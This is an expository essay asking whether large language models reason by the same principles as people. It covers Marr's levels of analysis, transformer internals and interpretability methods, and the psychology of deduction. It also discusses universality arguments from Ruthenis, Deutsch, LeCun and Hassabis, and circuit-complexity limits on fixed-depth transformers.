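# Whether Deep Learning Systems Reason by the Same Principles as People

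## What counts as reasoning by the same principles

Deep learning is a method of building software in which a computer adjusts the strengths of millions or billions of connections in an artificial neural network until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Its best-known products are large language models (LLMs), which generate text piece by piece and underlie assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. LLMs now write software and prove new theorems, and researchers in several fields disagree about whether LLMs reason as people do when performing these tasks. The dispute is about general reasoning, which means solving problems across open-ended domains, including unfamiliar ones, by drawing inferences and not only by recalling answers. Some researchers argue that there is only one basic way to do this, so any machine capable of it must share certain structures with the human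 mind. Others think LLMs work quite differently from the human mind but often reach the same answers.

Both sides agree that brains and computer chips have different parts. They disagree about whether the two are the same in a more abstract sense. Cognitive science has a standard vocabulary for this kind of sameness, which comes from the study of vision.

### Marr's levels of analysis

Suppose Anna and Ben each sort a pack of cards, and both packs start in the same shuffled order. Anna picks up one card at a time and puts it in its place among those already in her hand. Ben deals the cards into four piles by suit, sorts each pile, and stacks them. The finished packs are identical, so nobody could tell from them who sorted which, but anyone who interrupted Anna and Ben halfway through could tell immediately.

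In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any process of this kind. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute, and Anna and Ben are the same at this level. They differ at the algorithmic level, which concerns how the system represents its input and output and what procedure leads from one to the other. The implementation level concerns what physical parts carry out the procedure, and a robot arm could follow Anna's method as well as Anna does.

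Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. It adds prices rather than, say, multiplying them because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods does not affect the total, that paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and that returning an item cancels its price. Together, these conditions define addition, whatever numerals or gears the machine contains. A child who adds in columns from right to left, carrying when necessary, may be using the same algorithm as the register on entirely different hardware.

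A representation, in Marr's sense, is a formal system for making certain information explicit, and the choice of representation affects which operations are easy. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, XXXVII in Roman and 100101 in binary. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic notation and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. So a claim that two systems share an algorithm usually implies something about their representations.

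The levels constrain one another only loosely. Hardware does affect the choice of method. Connections are easier to make in a brain than in a conventional computer, which favours parallel methods in the brain. But Marr dismissed the argument that brains and computers must work differently because one is parallel and the other serial, since a programmer can rewrite any parallel procedure as a serial one. The number of levels can also vary, and an earlier paper of his, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, has four.

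Marr suggested telling apart two algorithms whose results agree by pushing them until they fail, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed two algorithms for stereo vision, the matching of the two eyes' images to recover depth. Both implemented the same computational theory, but experiments on human perception counted against the first and in favour of the second. Comparisons of human and machine errors still follow this logic.

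### Same problem, same algorithm, same learning

Two systems share principles in the weakest sense when they solve the same problem, as Anna and Ben do. With an LLM, it is harder to say which problem that is. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, begin their computational-level analysis with the training objective, predicting the next piece of text, because developers define it explicitly. But a user who asks for a proof poses a different problem, and a model can solve that too, so it may be correct to describe the model both as predicting text and as proving theorems. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that evolution's objectives, survival and reproduction, are also simple, yet they gave rise to territorial defence and social bonds. We therefore can't infer how sophisticated a process is from the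 simplicity of the objective that shaped it.

A stronger claim is that the two systems use the same algorithm or the same representations. Good performance does not establish this. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) warns against inferring that someone's mind applies logical rules or Bayes' rule (the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence) just because their behaviour agrees with them. The formalism may only be the right description of the problem, while a quite different mechanism approximates the solution very well. The warning applies to people and networks alike. Whether two algorithms count as the same also depends on how finely they are compared. At a coarse enough level of description, Anna and Ben both "compare cards and move them", and the difference between their methods disappears, so a claim of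 shared algorithms means little unless the level of detail is specified.

Poggio, Marr's collaborator, came to think that the framework had left out learning. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), he proposed adding learning as a level above the computational one, with evolution above that. He reasoned that an engineer who knows how a system learns an ability can reproduce the ability without understanding the resulting algorithm. This is a fair description of deep learning, although Poggio dismisses deep networks in the same paper as "likely to be just a distraction". He printed his colleagues' objections at the end. Joel Leibo could not see how anyone would describe a complex system completely at a "learning level", and Keith Nishihara suggested that learning has a computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms of its own.

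Nishihara's arrangement is more useful for neural networks because it treats learning as a second process, about which one can ask all of Marr's questions again. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) makes the same distinction. Some earlier work applied Marr's levels to the training process, so "the algorithm" meant the learning algorithm. One can equally apply them to the trained model, where "the algorithm" means whatever procedure the model has acquired. The phrase "the algorithm of an LLM" can therefore mean either one.

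These forms of sameness do not always occur together. The child and the cash register use the same algorithm, but the child learned to carry digits from a teacher, while an engineer built carrying into the register. Two pupils who sit through identical lessons may leave with different methods. Evidence that a network learns differently from a child therefore does not show that it reasons differently from an adult, and a shared method of learning would not guarantee a shared method of reasoning.

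### How a large language model works

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, a network design from 2017. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token then receives a vector, a long list of numbers adjusted during training. One can think of the vector as encoding the token's possible meanings.

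The vectors pass through a fixed series of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, describe the flow as a shared channel to which each layer adds something:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information between positions in the text. The layer uses the vector at each position to compute a query (roughly, what information is relevant to this position), a key (what information the position holds) and a value (the information it passes on). The match between one position's query *q* and another's key *k* is the number *q·k*/√*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in each of those vectors. The softmax function turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted sum of the values. So the vector for "bat" can lose its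 animal associations if "baseball" came earlier. Each layer has several such attention heads working in parallel. The feed-forward part, often called an MLP, then transforms each position's vector separately.

After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run from input to output is called a forward pass and produces one token.

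A network starts training with random connection strengths, called weights. It predicts the next token in text that may run to trillions of tokens. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how each weight contributed to the error and in which direction to adjust it. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or inference. Developers then train the model on examples of instructions it should follow and on human ratings of its outputs. For reasoning, they add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model generates many attempts at a mathematical or programming task, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. In its simplest form, this method rewards a correct final answer regardless of the steps the model took to reach it.

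A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. In *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) distinguish implicit reasoning, which happens within the layers during a forward pass, from explicit reasoning, which the model writes out. The number of layers limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence within one pass. Written steps add more passes, one for each token, and serve as an external memory because later passes can attend to them. But the steps are output like any other text, so they may not faithfully report the computation that produced the answer. A model might write a tidy derivation and reach its answer some other way.

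Keller and Eisenmann note that developers already understand much about how an LLM works. The hardware consists of logic gates, the program is a series of matrix multiplications, and the developers chose the training objective. Yet none of this allows them to predict what an LLM will be able to do. In Marr's terms, they know the implementation and the learning process, but they still have to discover the algorithm that the trained model uses on a given problem, which is encoded in the values of billions of weights.

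### Looking inside a network

Interpretability researchers try to discover how a deep learning system reaches its answers. They have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can record every number in an open network and change any of them. In a typical brain scan, a single unit averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers run a model on many inputs, record its internal activity at some layer, and train a small classifier to predict a property of the input from that activity alone. As Barez and colleagues stress, a successful probe shows that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe by Bürger and colleagues that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activity in the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, a small LLM. Keller and Eisenmann probably go too far when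 they conclude that the model itself determines the truth of a statement early on, even where it later produces a wrong answer. A complicated probe may even compute the property itself from other information in the activity, so careful researchers prefer simple probes and compare them with probes of random activity. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't detect.

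To find out whether a model depends on some internal activity, researchers change it. Take a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and the corresponding sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". In activation patching, one copies the activity of some component from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The effect of the component is

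effect = *M*(normal run) − *M*(patched run)

where *M* is some measure of the output, such as how strongly the model favours "Paris" over "Rome". A large effect shows that the component matters to the answer on that input. Another method removes information. If a probe has found that a property lies along a direction *w* in the activity *h*, one subtracts that part, replacing *h* with *h* − (*h·w*/‖*w*‖²)*w*, and sees whether performance suffers.

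Interventions are the best evidence available, but they have weaknesses. Disabling a component may have no effect even if the network normally uses it, because networks often contain redundant pathways that take over. Erasing one piece of information can damage others. An intervention can also show that a component matters a great deal without showing what it does.

Researchers trace circuits to try to answer that last question. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the textbook example, a small transformer continues a repeated pattern by predicting C after the sequence A B C A B. It does this with two kinds of attention head. One writes into each position a record of the previous token, so the position of C records that B came before it. The other, operating at the second B, finds the position with that record and raises the probability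 of C. This procedure, recovered from the model's weights, is an algorithm in Marr's sense.

Researchers test whether a proposed circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. It is necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when the rest of the network carries activity from an altered input. Small circuits seldom pass both tests in full; according to Barez and colleagues, they typically account for 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. A newer technique replaces parts of the network with an approximation that is easier to interpret, then draws a graph of the influences behind one response. Errors in the approximation carry over to the graph, and a person usually has to prune it. Most of these methods explain only a single token, which limits their use for reasoning that runs over thousands.

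Researchers can match a network's activity to the steps of an algorithm even if the network doesn't use that algorithm. Barez and colleagues cite a result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex translation between the two can match almost any network to almost any algorithm, even if the network's weights are random. A finding of shared algorithms is therefore more convincing when it relies on a simpler translation.

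### The human side of the comparison

Even if researchers recovered an LLM's algorithm in full, it would be unclear what to compare it with. Psychologists have studied deduction for over a century, often using syllogisms such as "Some artists are bakers; all bakers are chemists; therefore, some artists are chemists." There are only 64 possible pairs of premises, of which 27 yield a definite valid conclusion about the two end terms. In *Theories of the Syllogism*, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012) counted twelve rival theories and called the existence of so many "a small disaster". They checked the theories against six experiments that covered all 64 pairs and found none adequate, even though the problem had seemed small enough for cognitive science to solve.

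The theories fall into three families, which explain the inference about the artists differently. On heuristic accounts, the word "some" in a premise simply makes a conclusion with "some" attractive. On formal-rule accounts, the mind takes an arbitrary artist who is a baker, applies the rule about bakers, and derives that the artist is a chemist. On model-based accounts, it imagines a few individuals who fit the premises and checks what is true of them. All three processes lead to the right conclusion here, as Anna's and Ben's did with their cards. The accounts differ on harder cases and in the errors they predict.

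The disagreement extends to the computational level. Earlier researchers judged human inference by classical logic. The book *Human Reasoning* describes a newer Bayesian approach, in which people mostly draw probable conclusions from beliefs they hold with some degree of confidence. On that view, a participant who rejects a valid argument may be solving a different problem from the one the experimenter intended.

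Asking people how they reason is of limited help in finding the principles they use. In *Reasoning beyond clicks*, participants who explained their inferences cited counterexamples more often than likelihoods, which the paper takes as strong support for mental models. But Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, in *Psychological Review*, observe that introspection reveals little about how people reason, and say this is why there are so many theories. People's explanations can therefore differ from their actual reasoning, much as a language model's chain of thought can differ from the computation behind it.

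It is fairly well established that people without training in logic can make deductions, as they do when they solve a Sudoku, and laboratory studies of syllogisms agree closely about which ones are hard. Deductive ability varies widely between individuals, and Johnson-Laird (2015) notes that it correlates with intelligence and with the capacity of working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoners?* finds "no real consensus" on the processes behind human deduction and presents evidence that people fall into two groups that use different strategies. If that is right, a network that reasoned by building small models of the premises would share an algorithm with some people and not with others.

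## The arguments that every general reasoner must share one design

If people can make the same deductions by different strategies, anything all general reasoners share must be more basic than a way of handling syllogisms. A universality argument is an argument that every general reasoner, evolved or engineered, must have such a common core. The physicist David Deutsch gave a well-known version in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), applied similar reasoning to neural networks in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong.

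Ruthenis wanted to explain why alignment researchers disagree so sharply about the danger from advanced AI. He traced much of the disagreement to a belief he holds himself, that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. His argument has four premises:

1. Some capacities are all-or-nothing. A computer that can run any program can do things that a computer falling slightly short of this can't do at all.
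2. Some capacities have only one correct form. Probability theory, on this view, is the only consistent way to reason from incomplete information.
3. People can model anything. With enough time and paper, a person can come to understand any system that mathematics can describe.
4. Any agent in a world larger than its mind needs the same ability, because it can't store the world in full detail and can't know in advance which simplifications will work.

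Ruthenis concludes that any generally capable agent would have to be general in exactly the sense that people are. He uses computers and probability as analogies to show that all-or-nothing capacities and uniquely correct methods exist, but his conclusion rests mainly on his claims about people and agents.

### The low threshold for universal computation

A Turing machine, the idealized computer Alan Turing described in 1936, reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of instructions. A system is computationally universal, or Turing-complete, if it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, given enough memory and time. A machine with only a fixed number of internal states is not universal. It can check whether the brackets in a formula match only up to some depth of nesting, whereas a Turing machine with suitable instructions can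 check any formula.

A commenter on the post, cfoster0, accepted that this threshold exists but pointed out that it is extremely low. One of cfoster0's examples is Rule 110, an endless row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes 1 unless it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, or it and both its neighbours are all 1. With the right starting pattern, this row can carry out any computation that a laptop can, though very slowly. Ordinary computers passed the threshold decades ago without becoming intelligent. Someone still had to find good programs for them, and universality does not make good programs easy to find.

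Ruthenis replied that a universally capable system needs a Turing-complete way of constructing models, so that it can describe any new environment, and a planning algorithm that can take any such model and work out what to do. He calls only the planner "general intelligence", and he thinks it is all-or-nothing because the model-building it depends on is all-or-nothing.

Ruthenis gives the example of a person who has lost all memory of tic-tac-toe. Someone explains the rules to her and says that in an hour she will play against a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects her to win easily. She might play practice games in her head, but he thinks she would first study the rules and see that, for instance, the centre square is a good one to take. He contrasts this with an animal that finds an unfamiliar fruit, eats it, and likes or dislikes the taste. The animal simultaneously learns what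 the fruit is and whether to eat it. On his account, an animal that somehow acquired the concept without the experience would have no use for it, because its planning machinery could not accept the new concept as an input.

cfoster0 answered that researchers have already combined universal computation with planning, in many ways. The purest case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its environment, gives simpler models more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Exact AIXI would require unlimited computation, and its approximations have not produced results to match their generality. Most progress, cfoster0 argued, has come from other improvements. Ruthenis replied that general intelligence is precisely an algorithm for deriving those other improvements. According to cfoster0, however, general strategies such as the scientific method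 leave out most of the work, which consists in slowly accumulating specific knowledge and techniques.

AIXI is a problem for Ruthenis's argument because it meets both of his requirements in theory, but nobody can run it. What distinguishes a capable reasoner must therefore include planning with a practical amount of computation, which is a matter of degree. Ruthenis partly accepts this. He says that the planner is only useful on top of a complicated world model and a large stock of heuristics (shortcuts that work on some range of cases), and that if it were useful alone, programmers would have written it by hand last century. cfoster0 replied that hand-written AI did succeed in proof assistants, planning software and computer algebra, but with a different algorithm for each job.

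### Correct answers and the methods that produce them

For the claim that probability theory has no correct rival, Ruthenis relies on the physicist E. T. Jaynes's textbook *Probability Theory*. Suppose a reasoner assigns a number to the plausibility of each statement, adjusts it in the direction common sense suggests when evidence comes in, and never gets two different numbers from the same information by two routes. Under some technical assumptions, and apart from a choice of scale, the numbers must then obey two rules:

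*p*(A and B) = *p*(A) · *p*(B given A)

*p*(A) + *p*(not A) = 1

These rules constrain a reasoner's answers but not how it reaches them. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. A patient tests positive. One doctor puts the figures into Bayes' rule. Another imagines a thousand patients, of whom nine are ill and test positive while about 89 are healthy and test positive, and divides 9 by 98. A third has seen many such patients and remembers how often they turned out to be ill. All three answer "about 9%" and are coherent on this question, although the third could not work out the new figure if the disease became more common. In Marr's terms, the theorem concerns the computational level, but a universality argument needs a conclusion about algorithms.

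Computational universality implies even less about method. A universal machine can run any procedure, so it can sort cards as Anna does or as Ben does. If a brain and a network are both universal, each could in principle imitate the other, but they may normally work in different ways.

A defender of the shared-design view can reply that real systems have limited time and memory, and that only a few methods are efficient enough. This is partly right, but several efficient methods often remain. Anna could insert each new card by checking the middle of her hand, then the middle of the correct half, and so on. Or she could split the pack in half, sort each half by the same split-and-merge method, and merge the two. Either method takes 249 comparisons in the worst case for a pack of 52, which is close to the best possible, since no method based on comparing cards can guarantee fewer than 226.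 Yet their intermediate steps are very different. Efficiency might narrow the options more for general reasoning than for sorting, but nobody has proved that it does, so settling the question requires examining actual systems.

### Whether people can understand anything

Ruthenis's case for human universality begins with abstraction. People group a long series of chess moves into a strategy and a mass of traders into a market, which reduces the load on working memory. These larger units follow different rules from their parts. A ball does not behave like the particles it consists of, and the rules of storytelling have little to do with grammar. People nevertheless master the rules at each new level. Ruthenis argues that if everything in the universe is fundamentally a mathematical object, people can in principle understand all of it. Some systems may be too large to fit in anyone's head,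 but he regards this as a quantitative limit that pen and paper can often overcome.

Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He holds that people can do anything the laws of nature allow once they have the right knowledge, and that they can create this knowledge by explaining how the world works, so he calls them universal explainers. He argues that no alien or machine could understand things that no human ever could. If its advantage were only speed and memory, people could make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If it had some other advantage that no computing aid could supply, part of the world would be inexplicable to people, and Deutsch thinks that accepting this is no better than believing in the supernatural. On his view, an AI that could create explanations would therefore be able to understand the same things as a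 person.

Deutsch also expects this kind of reach to appear suddenly. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers grow, but ten digits are enough to write every whole number if a digit's position determines its value. He calls this kind of change a jump to universality and finds others in the history of alphabets and computers.

Both halves of Deutsch's dilemma are open to doubt. A process that people could never explain need not be supernatural, because it could obey ordinary laws and still be too intricate for any summary a human mind can use. As for speed and memory, extra paper helps a person compute but doesn't necessarily help her understand. A patient clerk could follow written instructions for simulating a physicist's brain, neuron by neuron, and learn no physics. To understand the result, she would have to compress it into a few ideas that she could hold in mind together, and it is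 an open question whether every important process in the universe can be compressed that way. One reader of Ruthenis's post added that conscious thought, the most flexible part of the mind, can reliably follow a program for only tens of steps.

Deutsch and Ruthenis also disagree about what a universal mind does. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then criticize them. Deutsch denies that science works by assigning probabilities to theories, while Ruthenis treats probability theory as his model of correct reasoning. So people can agree that human understanding is universal and still disagree about the design behind it.

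The evidence that people can model anything is mostly that no one has found a counterexample. When a commenter asked Ruthenis how he knew that people are generally intelligent, he said he relied more or less on introspection, theory, and nobody having yet found anything people can't model. The commenter would have put more weight on humanity's success in science, and another reader replied that we don't know what we don't know.

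Ruthenis said that if he were wrong, he would expect to see, for example, octopuses often carrying out sequences of actions that benefited them in ways no human could work out. In reality, people always seem able to discover why an animal's plan succeeds. cfoster0 objected that much of the world was incomprehensible to early humans and became comprehensible as language and culture allowed them to pool observations and build better tools. Ruthenis agreed that understanding comes gradually but thought the ability to reach it was still special, since a pocket calculator has no internal state that would amount to having learned a new branch of physics.

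### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI disagreed about the same question. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's sense of their own generality is an illusion. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, his main example was chess, which people play badly because they lack the memory and speed to explore many possible sequences of moves. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says that a $30 gadget can beat most people at the game. He adds that people once made careers of filling in logarithm tables, which computers now do far better, and that human intelligence consists of whatever evolved because it was useful for survival.

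Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that any practical system has to specialize to some extent, but a general one can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The Decoder reports that he described both human brains and AI foundation models (large, broadly trained networks, including LLMs) as approximate Turing machines. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. He accepted that even Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, but found it remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

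The encyclopedia-style entry *general intelligence* takes a position between the two. It holds that people are general enough to work out special relativity and build skyscrapers without being born with either ability. But they are not perfectly general, since they learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, even though calculus is objectively simpler.

LeCun and Hassabis are largely answering different questions. People do perform very unevenly across tasks, as LeCun says, but Hassabis is right that this leaves open what they could learn in principle. Even if every step of Hassabis's argument is correct, it establishes little about shared design. It applies to any approximate Turing machine, and he counts both brains and foundation models as examples without showing that they work alike. LeCun denies that people are general, yet he still holds that an intelligent system works by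 predicting the consequences of its actions and using those predictions to plan.

### The no-free-lunch theorem and the structure of the world

Hassabis's concession about specialization refers to the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average on cases they have not yet seen. For example, two learners might see the binary sequence 1, 1, 1 and have to predict the next digit. One predicts that the pattern will continue with 1, and the other predicts 0. The full sequence could be 1110 or 1111, and each learner is right about one of them. The same holds for longer sequences and more sophisticated methods. A learner that does better than chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

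Finite memory is a separate limit. Consider a rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of sixty yes-or-no inputs. Storing an arbitrary rule like this takes 2⁶⁰ bits, roughly 10¹⁸. A human brain has something like 10¹⁴ connections, so even at a generous ten bits per connection it could store only about a thousandth of that. Most of these rules are therefore too big for any person to learn.

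Both results weaken universality arguments less than they may appear to, because nearly all of these problems have no pattern. The real world does have patterns, and Ruthenis's premise about agents depends on them. He points out that an agent is part of the world it has to deal with, so it can't contain a complete copy of that world and has to work with summaries. It can do so only because the world can be summarized. LeCun makes the same point in *Learning Abstractions* with the ideal gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature without using the position and speed of every molecule.

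But this defence weakens the conclusion Ruthenis wants. If an agent needs to deal only with the patterns the world contains, it doesn't need the ability to model every mathematical object. Ruthenis answers that an agent can never know what the next level of abstraction will be like, since knowing chemistry does little to help it predict geopolitics. This may be a good reason for a scientist to want unlimited flexibility, but it doesn't show that every agent needs it. Octopuses also live in a world far larger than their minds, and they manage without physics or politics. One could restrict the premise to agents that must cope with any environment, but that would make it nearly circular, because such agents are fully general by definition.

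No-free-lunch reasoning also makes it harder to argue that every general reasoner must share one design. A learner succeeds when its expectations suit its environment, so two learners in the same environment might have similar expectations. But a child learns largely by moving, touching and looking, while an LLM begins with text. How far the two sets of data contain the same patterns depends on the world and can't be derived from the definition of a general reasoner.

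### A threshold or a matter of degree

Much of the debate under the post concerned whether generality comes all at once. cfoster0 thought it didn't, since many animals remember, pursue goals and learn flexibly. In cfoster0's view, humans pulled ahead because language let them accumulate what each generation had learned, so the explanation doesn't also need a special human algorithm. Ruthenis replied that the two explanations are equivalent, because a species can't have language and culture without general intelligence. cfoster0 doubted that language required any new planning machinery and considered this an empirical question.

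Another reader cited the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, which suggests that people gradually built up their ability to handle abstract problems. The reader said that human ancestors a couple of million years ago had enough language to handle a somewhat wider range of mental tasks than other apes, and that writing and new concepts later extended the range. The reader alternated between doubting that people have general intelligence in Ruthenis's sense and believing that most animals and LLMs have it too.

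Gradual change can also lead to a sudden difference. One commenter on the post offered the geometric series as a model:

*a* + *ar* + *ar*² + *ar*³ + … = *a*/(1 − *r*), for *r* between 0 and 1

When *r* is 0.5 the sum is 2*a*, at 0.8 it is 5*a*, and at 0.9 it is 10*a*. At 1 the sum grows without limit. If *r* measures how much each new idea helps a system reach further ideas, steady increases in *r* would bring modest gains for a long time and then runaway growth. A different commenter agreed with Ruthenis that universality is all-or-nothing, but expected the underlying learned heuristics to become more general gradually, with no jump in ability when a system becomes universal. Ruthenis thought that a system able to build on its own concepts would begin to rely on chains of its own abstractions instead of fixed heuristics. The commenter asked why this feedback loop should be so much more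 powerful than existing ones, such as AI systems helping researchers build better AI. Ruthenis acknowledged that this part of the argument needed more work.

He also separates the mechanism from its visible effects. The general component of a mind might have little computing power, run only occasionally, or be overridden by instincts. He notes that *Homo sapiens* hunted and gathered for thousands of years with modern-sized brains before building a civilization. These allowances make his claim hard to refute from behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that general intelligence is an ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, not a unified capacity. It predicts that AI will combine superhuman skill in some areas with surprising mistakes in others. Ruthenis could accept this prediction and attribute the unevenness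 to the parts surrounding a common core. Deciding between the two accounts would require looking for the core inside the system. In 2023, Ruthenis believed that LLMs lacked it and only recombined modules from training.

Whether generality has a threshold is a separate question from whether it has a single design. Quite different systems could cross the same threshold, as Rule 110 and a laptop have, and a capacity that grows gradually could depend on the same structures at every stage.

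### The structures these arguments imply

Neither Ruthenis nor Deutsch lists the parts that every general reasoner must have, but we can reconstruct a list by asking what a system would need in order to do what they describe. The list below has six structures, and the woman with an hour to prepare for tic-tac-toe needs all of them in some form.

She needs open-ended computation, which means she can work through intermediate results for as long as the problem requires and has somewhere to store them. Tic-tac-toe is small, but she needs the same ability for games with no fixed length. This requirement follows most directly from the arguments, since a system that always stops after a fixed number of steps can't solve problems that need more. The storage may be outside the system, as when a person uses paper.

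She needs coherent inference, meaning that her degrees of belief fit together and change appropriately with evidence. Her opponent moves at random. If she has two in a row and six squares are empty, it has only a one in six chance of blocking her, so she can reasonably follow a plan that would be foolish against an expert. Ruthenis's appeal to probability theory supports the need for coherence, while Deutsch would describe good reasoning in other terms. As the three doctors illustrate, very different procedures can produce coherent answers.

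A world model is an internal representation of how a situation is arranged and how it changes. Someone playing a board game, for example, has to know what the board will look like after a move she hasn't made. Planning means using the model to find actions that lead to a desired result. Ruthenis considers goals inseparable from general intelligence because every step of reasoning is a step toward some outcome, though the outcome can be anything. LeCun also wants a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a search for actions that reach a target, even though he rejects the notion of general intelligence. A simpler system could play well without a world model or planning by storing a good move for each position, but it would have to acquire those moves before its first game.

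Composable rules are rules whose parts a system can recombine and apply to new things. "Three in a line wins" holds for crosses and noughts, for rows and diagonals, and would also hold for pebbles and shells. Ruthenis and Deutsch say least about this structure, but both their arguments depend on it. A planner that accepts any model has to handle unfamiliar objects, and Deutsch's example of the ten digits shows how a few symbols and a rule for combining them can represent an unlimited range of numbers. The arguments leave open whether the mind must store such rules explicitly, as a programming language does, or a network could achieve the same effect with patterns of activity.

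The remaining structure is the ability to form new concepts. During her hour the player may notice that some moves, which chess players call forks, create two threats at once, only one of which her opponent can block. Once she has the idea, she can look for forks without examining every continuation, and she can use them in longer plans. Ruthenis's chains of abstractions consist of steps like this, and Deutsch's explainers need such steps whenever existing ideas are inadequate. An observer would have trouble telling whether she had invented the concept or read about it.

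## Open-ended computation with memory and repeated steps

In its full form, open-ended computation is computational universality, which requires both repeatable steps and memory that can grow. A machine that couldn't repeat its steps would do the same limited amount of work on every problem. A machine with fixed memory would have a finite number of possible states, so a long enough computation would return to an earlier state and repeat the same steps forever.

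A variant of the shell game is a good test of whether a language model has memory and can carry out repeated steps. Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. The model reads a list of swaps, such as "exchange the cups in places 2 and 4", and must then give the final order. Tracking the cups takes very little memory, since five cups have only 120 possible orders and seven bits can record any one of them. But the list of swaps can be any length.

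### Why a single forward pass runs out of layers

A forward pass has the same number of layers for ten swaps as for ten thousand. Its working memory is one vector per token at each layer, so the length of the input determines the amount of memory, and the network can't create more partway through a hard problem.

Suppose a network tracks the cups by following the swaps in order, as a person would. At some layer, the vector at the first swap encodes the order of the cups after that swap. Attention in the next layer can carry this to the position of the second swap, where the feed-forward part computes the order after two swaps. The position of the third swap can use that result only in the following layer, because each layer works on the output of the one below. Each swap therefore needs another layer, so a network with 60 layers can track about 60 swaps this way.

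A better method is to combine neighbouring swaps. Swaps 1 and 2 together amount to a single rearrangement of the row, as do swaps 3 and 4, and a network can work out all these pairs at the same time. The next round combines the pairs into fours. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) uses a tree of this kind to prove that circuits can track the cups if their depth grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps. This growth is very slow, but a network with a limited number of layers will still be too shallow for this method once there are enough swaps.

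Some puzzles have a shortcut that avoids the growth. If there are two cups and each line of a list reads "swap" or "leave", the cups finish in their original order exactly when the number of swaps is even, so a network only has to count the swaps. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that fixed-depth shortcuts exist whenever the possible rearrangements form a solvable group. Roughly, the puzzle then breaks down into stages, and the order of the moves within each stage doesn't matter. This property holds for puzzles with up to four cups but not for those with five.

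### The circuit class TC⁰

Complexity theorists compare the network to a circuit to establish what a fixed number of layers can do. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least a set number of them are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of these gates can solve under two restrictions. The longest path through the circuit must have the same length however long the input is, and the number of gates must grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Enough processors working in parallel could solve any problem in TC⁰ in constant time.

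Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that in a single pass a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume that each number inside the network has on the order of log *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens, which is enough to identify any position in the text. In outline, they replace each part of each layer with a small circuit and join the circuits together. Attention needs threshold gates to average over many positions, and a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth.

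Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallel processing. Hardware can process all positions in a transformer's input at once, which makes it practical to train on enormous amounts of text but leaves few steps that happen one after another. They suggest that any equally parallel design will have similar limits. Later work placed S4 and Mamba, two prominent rivals of the transformer, in TC⁰ as well.

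Tracking five cups is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, whose circuits have two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. As *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) recounts, David Barrington showed in the 1980s that a very simple translation turns any problem in NC¹ into a question about a series of rearrangements of five objects. So if fixed-depth threshold circuits could track the cups, they could solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Complexity theorists widely believe that they differ.

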